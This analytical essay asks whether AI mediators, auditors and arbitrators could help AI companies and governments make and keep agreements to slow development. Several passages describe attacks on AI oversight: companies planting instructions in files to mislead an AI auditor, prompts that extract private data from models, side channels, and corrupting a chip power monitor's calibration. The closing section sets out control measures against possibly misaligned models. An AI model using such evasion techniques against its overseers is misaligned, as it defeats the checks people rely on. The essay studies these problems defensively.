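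In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI delegates could remove most of these costs. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines a delivery truck's agent planning a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's delegate quotes a price for diesel fumes on their street, and the truck's agent pays it or takes another route. Negotiations that cost $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies, and ten thousand residents could form a bargaining coalition against a polluter almost instantly. At a cent per delegate, the 400 neighbours could organise for $4. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funding agency ARIA, makes much the same claim and writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs. Obadia's support is not quite independent, since Krier thanks him for comments on the essay.

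The economist Kevin Bryan doubts that slow bargaining is what keeps people from reaching agreements. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025) was answering other economists with a similar vision, but his reply also applies to Krier. He lists five obstacles in increasing order of difficulty. People must be able to tell an agent what they want, and the agent must actually try to do it. The agent must also deal with other agents, get information from people who may prefer to hide it, and have permission from customers, partners and regulators to act. Bryan thinks the last three are the hardest because they depend on institutions. Two agents may quickly write a 20,000-page contract covering every contingency, but he asks who would sign it and whether a person should be liable for a document nobody can read.

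Bryan compares AI agents with the motor vehicle. A farmer in 1885 could have foreseen driving to market, but the larger gains came from tractors, which needed new ploughs, grain silos, bigger farms and trained mechanics. Thirty years later, the farmer would still have lacked many of the benefits. The comparison probably holds for contracts between large organisations, where many people must change how they work. An informal understanding between the heads of two companies needs fewer new institutions, though it is easier to break.

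A reader who replied to Krier's essay raised a different problem, which is that some friction carries information. A job application that takes an evening to write shows that the applicant is interested. Now that AI can produce hundreds of tailored applications, employers find it harder to tell who wants the job. A company that sends its chief executive abroad for a week of talks also shows that it takes them seriously, which it can't show by sending an AI delegate that costs pennies. The reader also mentioned an AI interviewer that had impressed him, so better tools may replace some of the lost signals.

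Krier accepts several limits to his scheme. Somebody has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and he treats that as a constitutional choice because it determines who ends up richer. Courts must enforce the deals. He also excludes catastrophic risks, because a person who wants to release a pathogen isn't looking for a bargain, and he thinks the state should forbid technologies that let one actor threaten civilisation. That exclusion removes much of the AI race from his scheme. Two companies can bargain over the cost of a delay, but the danger they impose on everybody else is closer to the kind of harm he thinks no payment can settle.

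A property developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street may face a holdout who demands a fortune. Krier proposes that the homeowners pool their delegates. Each owner privately enters the lowest price she would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that owners then have reason to be honest, because inflating a price may prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway. This is too optimistic. If the developer needs every house, the common price has to satisfy the most reluctant owner, who can raise her own payment by exaggerating her reluctance. Leading AI developers could exaggerate their reluctance in the same way if a pause needed the consent of every one of them.

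### A limit that intelligence does not remove

Faster messages don't stop people from misstating what a deal is worth to them. Each of the 400 neighbours has a reason to tell the mediator that he barely minds the noise, so that the others pay for the quiet, and the owner has a reason to claim that his night shift is worth far more than $500. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that such private information generally prevents some good deals, however cleverly people bargain.

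Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to himself and treats its worth to the other as a random number. An ideal trading procedure would give both a reason to report their values honestly, never make either expect to lose by taking part, and need no outside money. It would also be efficient, meaning that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do all of this if the two ranges of possible values overlap and any value within each range could occur.

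A textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, works through the simplest case, in which the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under an efficient procedure, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, since that is the chance that c is lower. A buyer whose value is higher by a tiny amount Δ could pretend that it was v. He would trade just as often at the same price and gain Δ × v more than the first buyer, so the procedure must give him at least that much more to keep him honest. Adding up these steps from 0 to v gives a buyer with value v a minimum expected gain of v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same argument gives sellers an average of 1/6. Buyers and sellers must therefore gain 1/3 in total to stay honest, but efficient trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

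Without an outsider, the buyer and seller trade under the best possible procedure only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In a simple game that achieves this, both sides write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a buyer who values the object at v offers 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller who values it at c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. If the object is worth 0.9 to the buyer and 0.3 to the seller, the offer is 0.68, the asking price is 0.45, and they trade at about 0.57. If it is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller, the offer is 0.48 and the asking price is 0.58, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have helped both.

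The gap d = v − c has probability density 1 − d for gaps between 0 and 1. The expected gain from a procedure that trades only at gaps of at least g is therefore the integral of d(1 − d) from g to 1:

| Who arranges the trade | Smallest gap at which trade happens | Expected gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal procedure, which would need a subsidy | 0 | 1/6 | all |
| The best procedure without a subsidy | 1/4 | 9/64 | 27/32, or 84% |
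| A broker that maximises its own profit | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/2 |

The best unsubsidised procedure misses 7 in 16 of the worthwhile trades, but it still captures 27/32 of the possible gain because the trades it misses are the least valuable. With a profit-seeking broker, trades produce only half of the possible gain, and the broker keeps half of that, which leaves the buyer and seller with a quarter. A company that sold access to the only trusted AI mediator would have the same profit motive to restrict trade.

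Smarter AI can't raise the 27/32 limit, because the proof already allows for a perfect mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any bargaining game, however long or subtle, has the same outcome as a procedure in which both sides honestly report their values to a coordinator in confidence. The proof therefore covers AI delegates that exchange a million offers a second. Forethought concedes that a party will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator, and hopes to build systems in which this is rarely worthwhile or parties can rarely tell when it would be.

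The theorem applies to information that only one party has, and AI could make less of it private. An AI mediator that reads a company's test results and schedules doesn't have to take the company's word for them, though it still can't tell how much the chief executive would sacrifice to be first. The philanthropist could also pay part of the leader's cost of waiting. The problem disappears if the ranges of possible values don't overlap. For example, if everyone knows that a wait costs the leader at most 2 and is worth at least 3 to the rival, a payment of 2.5 always leaves both better off. Better evidence about the danger could therefore make agreement easier even if both sides' exact values stayed private.

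Economists have found other exceptions. According to *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, the loss per person shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but this helps little when every leading developer must sign on to a pause. Garratt and Pycia (2014) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can sometimes trade efficiently without the original assumption about how people value money alongside the object.

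The theorem also undermines Coase's result that the machines stop regardless of who holds the right. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found that when both sides have private information of this kind, the most efficient procedure is biased towards the status quo. If the owner starts with the right to make noise, the machines will run on some nights when they should stop. AI developers mostly start with the right to train whatever they like, so bargaining alone would probably leave them racing more than they would want if they could see each other's true costs.

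### Whether a mediator can be neutral

Before an AI mediator can begin, somebody has to choose the starting position, who takes part, which question they answer and how the system combines their answers. Each choice makes some outcomes more likely, so critics can object that no deliberative procedure is neutral and that a "neutral AI mediator" only hides these choices behind software.

The rule for combining people's ratings can change which statement is chosen. In a small example, five people rate two draft statements out of ten. Four of them give the first draft 9 and the fifth gives it 1, while all five give the second draft 6. A rule that maximises the average rating chooses the first draft, with 7.4 against 6. A rule that protects the least satisfied person chooses the second, with 6 against 1. They both treat the five people identically. Tessler and colleagues report that a predecessor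 of the Habermas Machine explored versions of both rules. The Habermas Machine weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers after the first round, but gave minorities more than their share once it had processed the written criticisms.

Defenders of AI mediation can answer that human procedures have the same flaw. A committee chair sets the agenda, favors her friends when choosing who speaks, and writes the minutes. Pollsters know that the wording of a question changes the answers. Defenders can therefore argue that it is unfair to demand perfection from AI when nobody demands it from diplomats. But the scale is different, because a biased chair affects her own committee, while a popular AI mediator could push thousands of groups in the same direction at once.

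Tessler and colleagues reply more specifically that the Habermas Machine counts predicted votes by a stated rule, so people can see the rule, argue about it and replace it, for instance with one that gives minorities more weight. But a group can only choose among the drafts that the first model writes, and nobody can inspect how it writes them the way they can inspect a voting rule. Tessler and colleagues would therefore add tools that continually check whether the system's internal workings stay faithful to what participants wrote.

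Participants can also reject a statement they dislike, but the charity experiment suggests that this is a weak safeguard against bias, because people there trusted the process more under the conditions in which the facilitator was shifting their money. Parisi and colleagues detected the shifts only by comparing many groups, whereas the two companies will negotiate once. The companies could run the mediator repeatedly on the same facts with their names swapped, and see whether the proposed terms changed. This would reveal favouritism towards one company, but it would miss any slant in the question they gave the mediator.

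People could make that choice themselves instead of leaving it to the software. Beacock and Saltz (2025), in *Facilitation in the AI Era*, studied 22 human facilitators and described how to build AI tools that support their work. A person both companies trusted could frame the question and choose the procedure, while the AI did the interviewing and drafting. That person would be answerable for the choices, but the process would lose some of the speed that made AI mediation attractive.

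The objection is right that strict neutrality is impossible, but rivals only need a procedure that neither side expects to work against its interests, and two companies with good lawyers can probably find one. They have less reason to care about a bias that suits them both. For example, if they ask the AI mediator how long to wait before training the next model, it will look for a number of months and won't consider whether they should train the model at all, which many people outside the negotiation would have asked.

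## How AI could help people keep agreements

Suppose the two companies settle on a four-month wait. Each could still gain by training its larger model in secret, and each knows this about the other. To check that its rival is waiting, a company would have to see how the rival uses its chips, what code it runs and how well its newest models perform, which AI companies guard more closely than anything else. So both may refuse to sign a deal they both want. Forethought thinks many deals can't be made because they are too hard to monitor. It proposes AI auditors that would read a company's secrets and report only whether the company kept its promise.

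### How much checking is enough

When the two-company game is a prisoner's dilemma, a company gets 3 if both are careful and 4 if it races while its rival is careful. If a monitor catches a racing company with probability p, and a company that is caught gets a penalty F, then racing against a careful rival is worth 4 − pF on average. Being careful is better if 3 > 4 − pF, or pF > 1. A penalty of 2 therefore deters cheating only if the monitor catches more than half of all cheats, while a penalty of 10 requires it to catch just over a tenth.

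If the rival is racing, a company gets 0 by being careful and 1 − pF by racing, so it still does better by being careful when pF > 1. But this holds only if someone will enforce the penalty after both have cheated. A court or a government might do so. If the only penalty is that the rival stops waiting too, that penalty has no effect once the rival is already racing. The companies are then back in an assurance game, where each has to trust the other.

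Heavy penalties need accurate monitors, because a monitor can wrongly flag a careful company. If this happens with probability q, being careful is worth 3 − qF and the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. With a penalty of 20 and a one-in-ten chance of a false accusation, a careful company can expect 3 − 2 = 1, the same as if nobody signed and both raced. Somebody must also be able to collect the penalty. A company that had secretly built superintelligence could probably ignore a fine, so the monitor has to detect cheating before it gives the company a decisive lead.

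### Confidential monitoring, step by step

In Forethought's design, the two companies first hire an AI auditor together and agree on its questions, such as whether either has trained a model above a certain size since 1 March. The auditor then reads all of one company's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It reports its answers, how good its access was, and whether it noticed any attempt to mislead it. Both companies receive the report, and the auditor's operator deletes the data. A human inspector could read the same data but would still remember it afterwards.

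*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) argues that a capable model can sometimes act as a trusted third party, provided it keeps no memory between sessions, its environment controls what information can get out, and the parties have reason to trust its work.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which one party sends questions to an AI auditor, which searches the other party's files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, so forty questions can leak at most 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. But a single bit can reveal whether a rival's newest model has finished training, and two bitter competitors could learn from it that they are level. So the companies have to agree on which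 questions will be asked as well as how many.

Rowstron tried the auditor on the code behind 21 computer science papers. It usually confirmed both that the code implemented its paper and that the code had produced the results. Five answers were unexpected, but they looked correct when he checked them. When he paired the code with the wrong papers, the system answered no on both points every time. The audits with the correct papers took about 20 to 85 minutes each.

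### Where it breaks

A company that trains in secret could give the auditor records that leave out the training. Rowstron's system takes a digital fingerprint (a *hash*) of every file before the audit starts, so the company can't alter a file during the audit. The fingerprints don't prove that the company actually uses those files. Forethought suggests building auditors that try to detect whether their environment is real or fake.

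The company could also plant instructions to the auditor in its own files. Rowstron sees no practical way to keep these out, because the auditor has to read the files to do its job. His system instead makes both the company and the auditor sign a running record of what the auditor read, so a company that cheats this way leaves evidence a court could demand. This should deter a company that fears the courts, but not one that expects to win the race before any trial.

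Secrets can also leak through *side channels*, which are unintended signals such as how long the auditor takes to answer. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as twenty minutes. Attackers can also trick a language model into repeating what it has read. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, attacked three small models with questions designed to extract private details. Without protection, between 49 and 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote it if necessary. Leaks fell to about 5 per cent or less.

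Even if each attempt had only a 5 per cent chance of causing a leak, a rival that made forty independent attempts over a long audit would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one leak. Restricting the auditor to Rowstron's four fixed answers is safer, because it limits how much can leak however badly the model behaves, but it also prevents the auditor from explaining what it found.

The parties also need to know which program is reading the data. Some chips contain a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that the computer's owner can't look into. These chips can sign a statement of exactly what code is running there. Producing these statements added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time in Duddu and He's tests. Purely cryptographic methods don't need special hardware, but one that Duddu and He cite takes about five minutes to produce one token, roughly a word.

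A signed statement is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. Duddu and He assume that all parties trust the manufacturer, and they did not test side-channel attacks on the hardware. Rowstron's computer lacked the secure hardware, so he simulated it, and he sent the files to another company's model for analysis. The Chinese government may not want an American chip to guard its secrets, and the American government may not want a Chinese one. The statement also can't show that the model will judge honestly, which depends on whether the model is aligned.

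Finally, an honest auditor can be wrong. Three of Rowstron's questions were only about the code, such as whether it was of production quality, so changing the papers should not have affected the answers. Yet 18 of the 63 answers changed. Rowstron thinks these were borderline cases, but two companies are most likely to argue about such cases.

### AI arbitration

Suppose during the wait, the leading company retrains an old model to fix a security flaw, and its rival says this breaks the agreement. Forethought proposes an AI arbitrator for such disputes. Before anyone signs, the arbitrator reads the contract and asks both sides to confirm its interpretation. In this case, that might have revealed that nobody had defined "training". After a complaint, it collects documents and logs, interviews both companies and considers the case from several viewpoints, including legal precedent and common-sense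 morality. It then gives its decision and the reasons for it.

The companies could each deposit 2 with a third party, which would pay out automatically after a decision. Nobody would then have to chase a cheat for the money, although the monitor would still have to catch more than half of the cheats. The arbitrator would add a small sanction for evidence that was almost certainly fraudulent. A company that lost could pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review, pay more to involve human auditors, or go to court.

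Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of this but may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases. They also can't reliably handle conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, and nobody can yet prove that such a system is neutral. Forethought suggests running AI arbitrators alongside human ones on the same cases, with only the human decision counting. These trials would build trust and show how often the AI blamed a party that the human arbitrator cleared, which would help companies decide how large a penalty they could safely accept.

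### Checking an agreement on AI development

Agreements between governments are harder to check, because a state can hide an entire data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, divides the task into three parts. Inspectors would have to confirm that the computing work a country declares is what it claims and follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

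Inspectors could start counting chips now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe visits in which inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they need many staff and can't monitor a site continuously.

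Hidden sites are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They expect that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually identify a site with 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Better image analysis may not help much when the building has no distinctive features. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government concealed it.

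How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40 per cent of that, a hidden site would reach the limits in roughly these times:

| Hidden H100s | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
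|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A loose limit is therefore much easier to verify than a strict one. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model requires, so governments would have to lower the limit over time, and smaller hidden sites would begin to matter.

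Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor to one chip's power supply and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering requests. A statistical model fitted to those recordings then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods in which the chip was training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but at that rate a site monitoring 100,000 chips this way would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

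Kimpson also showed how an operator could corrupt a physical measurement. He added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of permitted work used to set the monitor's alarm level. The monitor then raised no alarm during one of the disguised training runs. It still flagged undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it was working. To prevent this, inspectors would need to control the chip while recording the permitted work.

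Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, instead propose recording all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on the cables would send the inspectors hashes of all the traffic, while the operator kept the data. The inspectors could later choose hashes at random and have a secure facility compare the matching data with the operator's declarations. Optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the inspectors received, so neither side would have to rely on a processor it didn't trust.

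If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching the operator, however much traffic there is. If only one in a million is false, the inspectors need 3.2 million checks for the same chance. The design is meant to stop the operator from sending out the results of secret training unnoticed, but it can't directly detect the training inside the building.

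An agreement might also require developers to test each large model before releasing it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running these tests in secure hardware. The developer and the auditor could then each keep their material private, and users could confirm that they are dealing with a model that passed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the extra encryption may slow AI systems unacceptably, and that auditors may learn too little from one chip's results about a model that runs on many.

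It is also unclear what the tests should measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads differed, so experts could tell the missiles apart by physical measurement. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will be harmful.

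Governments may have to restrict research too, since better algorithms make smaller sites more dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready to use.

An AI inspector would help most by reading code and logs to check whether companies are keeping an agreement. Kimpson's monitor can show that a chip is being used for training, but not whether the company is fixing a security flaw or building a larger model. An AI inspector could follow up thousands of alarms without revealing the companies' secrets. Scher and Thiergart think that an AI system both sides trusted could check complex claims about models in this way, if the technology develops favourably. An AI inspector would be much less useful for finding chips in an unidentified building.

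Most of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of methods needed years of research, although engineers could probably design and test one device for existing chips in less than two years. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to build a demonstration version of their device in a few months. That version would still have to withstand attacks by a government. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are closer to ready, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible.

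Governments that signed an agreement this year would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and informants. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. AI auditors would help mainly by making access easier to grant, since a country could let them look at more while revealing less to its rivals.

### Ostrom's test

Accurate monitoring doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features of arrangements that lasted, including monitoring, graduated sanctions, cheap ways to resolve disputes and a say in the rules for the people they affect.

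In some of the Spanish irrigation systems Elinor Ostrom described, farmers take water in turn. The next farmer in line watches the one whose turn is ending, so monitoring takes almost no extra work. Ostrom found that the monitors in lasting systems were either users themselves or accountable to the users. AI could make monitoring easy where it would otherwise take a lot of work, but it can't make the monitors accountable. For that, the parties need the power to question and dismiss whoever runs the AI auditor.

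The communities usually punished a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely. An AI arbitrator could fit penalties to offences and apply them consistently, but some institution must have the power to impose them. Light penalties can also be too small to meet the condition pF > 1. In the two-company game, a penalty of one half wouldn't deter racing even if detection were certain. Light penalties can work among farmers because they will be neighbours for years and one stolen turn of water rarely ruins anybody. AI companies could use them for a late report, but not for a secret training run that might decide the race.

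Cheap dispute resolution is the feature AI could supply best. Farmers around Valencia take their disputes to a water court that meets every Thursday, hears both sides in person and decides quickly. An AI arbitrator could be as quick and handle far more evidence. But the farmers elect the court's judges from among themselves, and an AI arbitrator would have to earn its authority in some other way.

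Ostrom also found that most people affected by the rules could take part in changing them. AI mediators could collect their opinions, and Forethought proposes *charter tech* that would predict how a new rule might shift power and how people could abuse the rule. Neither gives anyone a vote, so existing institutions would have to give the public a say in an agreement between two AI companies, which affects nearly everybody. Ostrom's cases are only a rough guide to an AI treaty, since each involved 50 to 15,000 people in a single country.

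### Threats and locked-in mistakes

Tools that make promises believable can also make threats believable. The leading company could program its systems to start training at once unless its rival accepted a two-month wait, and have an AI auditor confirm that nobody could cancel the instruction. The rival would probably give in, because a short wait is better than a race. But the rival could make a threat of its own, so each company has a reason to commit first, before it has thought carefully or learned what the other is doing. If both commit at about the same time, neither can back down, and both race. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races problem*.

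The companies could agree to use only auditors that refuse to certify threats and that confirm only terms both sides have signed. They could also have all commitments take effect at the same time, so that neither gains by committing first. These rules would help only if both companies accepted them before either had made a threat, and a company could still look for an auditor willing to certify its threats.

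Confidential monitoring could also strengthen agreements that harm everyone else. Price-fixing cartels often collapse because members secretly undercut each other, and an AI auditor could assure them that nobody was doing so. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible abuses. It would therefore favour speeding up particular tools that seem hard to misuse, such as openly conducted facilitation, over speeding up all coordination technology. Confidential monitoring remains a difficult choice because the secrecy that would persuade AI companies to let an auditor in would also help a cartel.

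Even a well-meant agreement can lock in a mistake. Suppose governments build a limit of 10²⁵ operations into every AI chip, and researchers then find a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of that. The chips would keep enforcing a limit that no longer protected anyone. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to know which technical rules would achieve their purpose. They recommend caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce rules. One precaution they suggest is requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Charter tech might find some mistakes in advance, but it could also help people exploit them, so Forethought wants it to be widely available.

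Treaties often deal with this problem by allowing members to leave. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Requiring notice preserves much of the purpose of the commitment. If a company must announce that it will resume training, its rival can prepare to resume on the same day. The company that leaves can then expect the payoff of 1 that each gets when both race, instead of the 4 it would have gained by racing in secret. It therefore has little reason to leave unless the agreement has become worse than having none.

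## What better coordination could do for alignment

Two companies might agree to wait four months before training a model that nobody knows how to align. Keeping that agreement reduces the risk from the model only if people use the time well, or if it leads the companies to a better decision about whether to train the model at all.

### From an agreement to a safer model

An agreement between AI companies could slow development, giving safety teams time to finish tests that a race would have cut short and to fix the problems they find. How much the extra time helps depends on when the companies pause. If they pause early, researchers can study only weak models, and the failures that matter most may not appear until models are stronger. If they pause late, researchers have better models to study but less room for mistakes. The companies therefore have to agree on the stage at which to pause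 as well as how long the pause should last.

An agreement can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of working on safety. A company that moves fifty engineers from capability to safety falls behind its rival unless the rival does the same. The companies could get more done by sharing results. If both are about to spend six months discovering that the same training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, one of them could study something else. Rivals hesitate to share such findings because research into how a model goes wrong often helps others build a better one. Sharing is less risky for a company when an agreement limits what its rival can build.

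The largest gain may come from companies deciding together when to go ahead with a new method. Suppose five companies each test a dangerous method, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If each acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If they go ahead only when at least three of the five think the method is safe, the chance falls to about 0.9 per cent. Both figures assume that the companies' mistakes are independent. A vote doesn't help if all five rely on the same flawed test, and sharing findings could make their mistakes more alike.

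### Buying time and doing without

A company gets these benefits while still planning to build the stronger model eventually. Such a delay works only if researchers can solve alignment before the agreement fails. Coordination could also let humanity do without superintelligence for centuries, or permanently. That requires no solution to alignment, but the agreement must never fail, because people would be as unprepared when it collapsed as when they signed it.

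In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, Raymond Douglas starts from the premise that people would end the world only by coordinating, governing or reasoning badly. He claims that above some level of collective competence, possibly a high one, humanity could remove most of the risk of destroying itself, perhaps permanently. He also assumes that AI will make this level easier to reach, partly by automating research in fields like game theory and political science, while making the world more dangerous. He concludes that in the limit, raising collective competence "lets us sidestep the alignment problem for as long as necessary".

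The argument depends mostly on the claim that there is a threshold. Douglas introduces this claim with "conversely", and a reader pointed out that it doesn't follow from the one before it. Everyone who drowns was too weak a swimmer for the water they were in, but that doesn't mean some level of skill would keep a swimmer safe in any sea. The reader guessed that no such threshold exists, because improving a society's knowledge, coordination and institutions is "an infinite endeavor". But he thought humanity might reach a position where it could be fairly confident of a very long future, provided it kept improving its methods.

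Douglas agreed. He said the feasible goal was a tipping point past which society can keep solving new problems as they come up, and that the work would probably never end.

Some rough numbers show how much this concession costs him. Suppose humanity relies on a treaty that forbids superintelligence. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the planners at AI Futures Project give their own imagined treaty between the United States and China about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If a treaty ran that risk in every decade, or if each decade's risk were half that of the decade before, its chances of surviving intact would be:

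| Years | Risk stays at 48% a decade | Risk halves every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 20 | 27% | 40% |
| 50 | 4% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 31% |

A treaty with a constant risk of failure can hold for a decade or so, but it is almost certain to fail eventually. If the risk keeps halving, the treaty has about a 31 per cent chance of lasting forever. Lasting safety is therefore possible even if the work never ends, as long as people get better at it faster than new dangers appear. Douglas's claim about sidestepping alignment depends on that rate of improvement, but his argument does not show that people would achieve it.

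Douglas points out that a dictator or a misaligned AI could quite easily keep the world from destroying itself. The hard part is for the world to become that coherent while staying "anchored to the good". Governments would have to be strong enough to stop anyone from building something catastrophic, and citizens strong enough to control those governments. One commenter feared that the necessary coordination would turn people into something like drones in a hive. Douglas thought this possible but unlikely because, unless the world is extremely fragile, a society has to rule out only a fairly small number of things.

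Another commenter asked what would prevent AI from producing a few factions that are hostile to one another, each peaceful and well organised internally but wrong about something important. This seems to me more serious than the worry about drones, because coordination within a group can make conflict between groups worse.

An AI system that helps each company carry out its own plans would speed up the race between them. To help with alignment, a tool has to help competing companies coordinate with each other.

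### Past the threshold

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D describe a possible *choice transition*, in which people or other actors gain the ability to decide which new forces will shape the world. Today many of those forces arise without anyone choosing them. For example, millions of separate decisions to buy meat, combined with market competition, produced factory farming, which many of the buyers find repugnant. After the transition, people would see such a result coming and could agree to avoid it.

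A human-led transition requires actors who have enough power, understand how new forces arise, care about the long run and can act together. A well-informed liberal democracy or an immortal dictator could meet these conditions. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D would prefer that a broad coalition meet them before any single actor can seize control. They expect AI to transform society before it becomes able to take over, with most of the danger arriving midway through a period of rapid self-improvement. That would give people some time with AI that is useful and still manageable. They think completing the transition in that time, "before having to face the hardest parts of alignment", is a promising target, though they doubt that anyone could do it today.

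A reader replied that almost all the earlier forces were forms of competition, so permanent steering would mean controlling every kind of competition, including competition within the steering group. Learning may depend on trying variations and keeping what works, which could let blind power-seeking return. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D have a similar worry about AI businesses. A company can now act with some conscience and still survive because its rivals also have human owners and employees and can't expand instantly to replace it, but rivals run by AI may have neither limit.

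*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, which Nora Ammann wrote with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, describes a path with no single threshold. Ammann fears that one actor will dominate everyone else, or that competition will erode whatever people value but lack the resources to defend. She proposes a coalition of humans and AI systems whose deals benefit every member. The coalition spends some of the gains on defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and some on things that make life good. This makes it less profitable to attack and more attractive to join, so it grows and has more to spend on both.

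According to the essay, this plan would fail if one actor had a decisive advantage over all the others. The essay also assumes that existing methods can produce powerful AI systems that are essentially aligned. Ammann's coalition therefore shows what coordination might add if alignment mostly works, but it gives no reason to delay work on alignment.

### A plan for the 2030s

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed attempt to show how a treaty could lead to aligned AI. Scott Alexander, who helped write it and supports the plan, explains its main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though he speaks only for himself.

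In the story, AI is heading for superintelligence in 2030. After several frightening incidents, the American government becomes convinced that it can't control events while racing China, and a wise president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears, and because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Inspectors locate about 98.5 per cent of the world's AI chips, and the two countries move them to data centres that each side can audit.

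The planners don't want the longest possible delay. Arms control treaties tend to break down after a decade or two. China might hide the missing 1.5 per cent of chips and use them to build a dangerous military AI, which the planners estimate would take more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also let smaller groups build dangerous systems, until inspectors could no longer find them all. Alexander adds that people would face other dangers while they waited, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent.

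So the two governments let AI improve in the early 2030s under a ceiling that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They use these systems to work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, one of the planners, says the aim is to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

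The expert-level systems may be misaligned, so the plan relies at first on *control*, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. Guards search people leaving the data centres. Network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything each system does and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Researchers also deliberately create misaligned systems under strict conditions to see how they behave.

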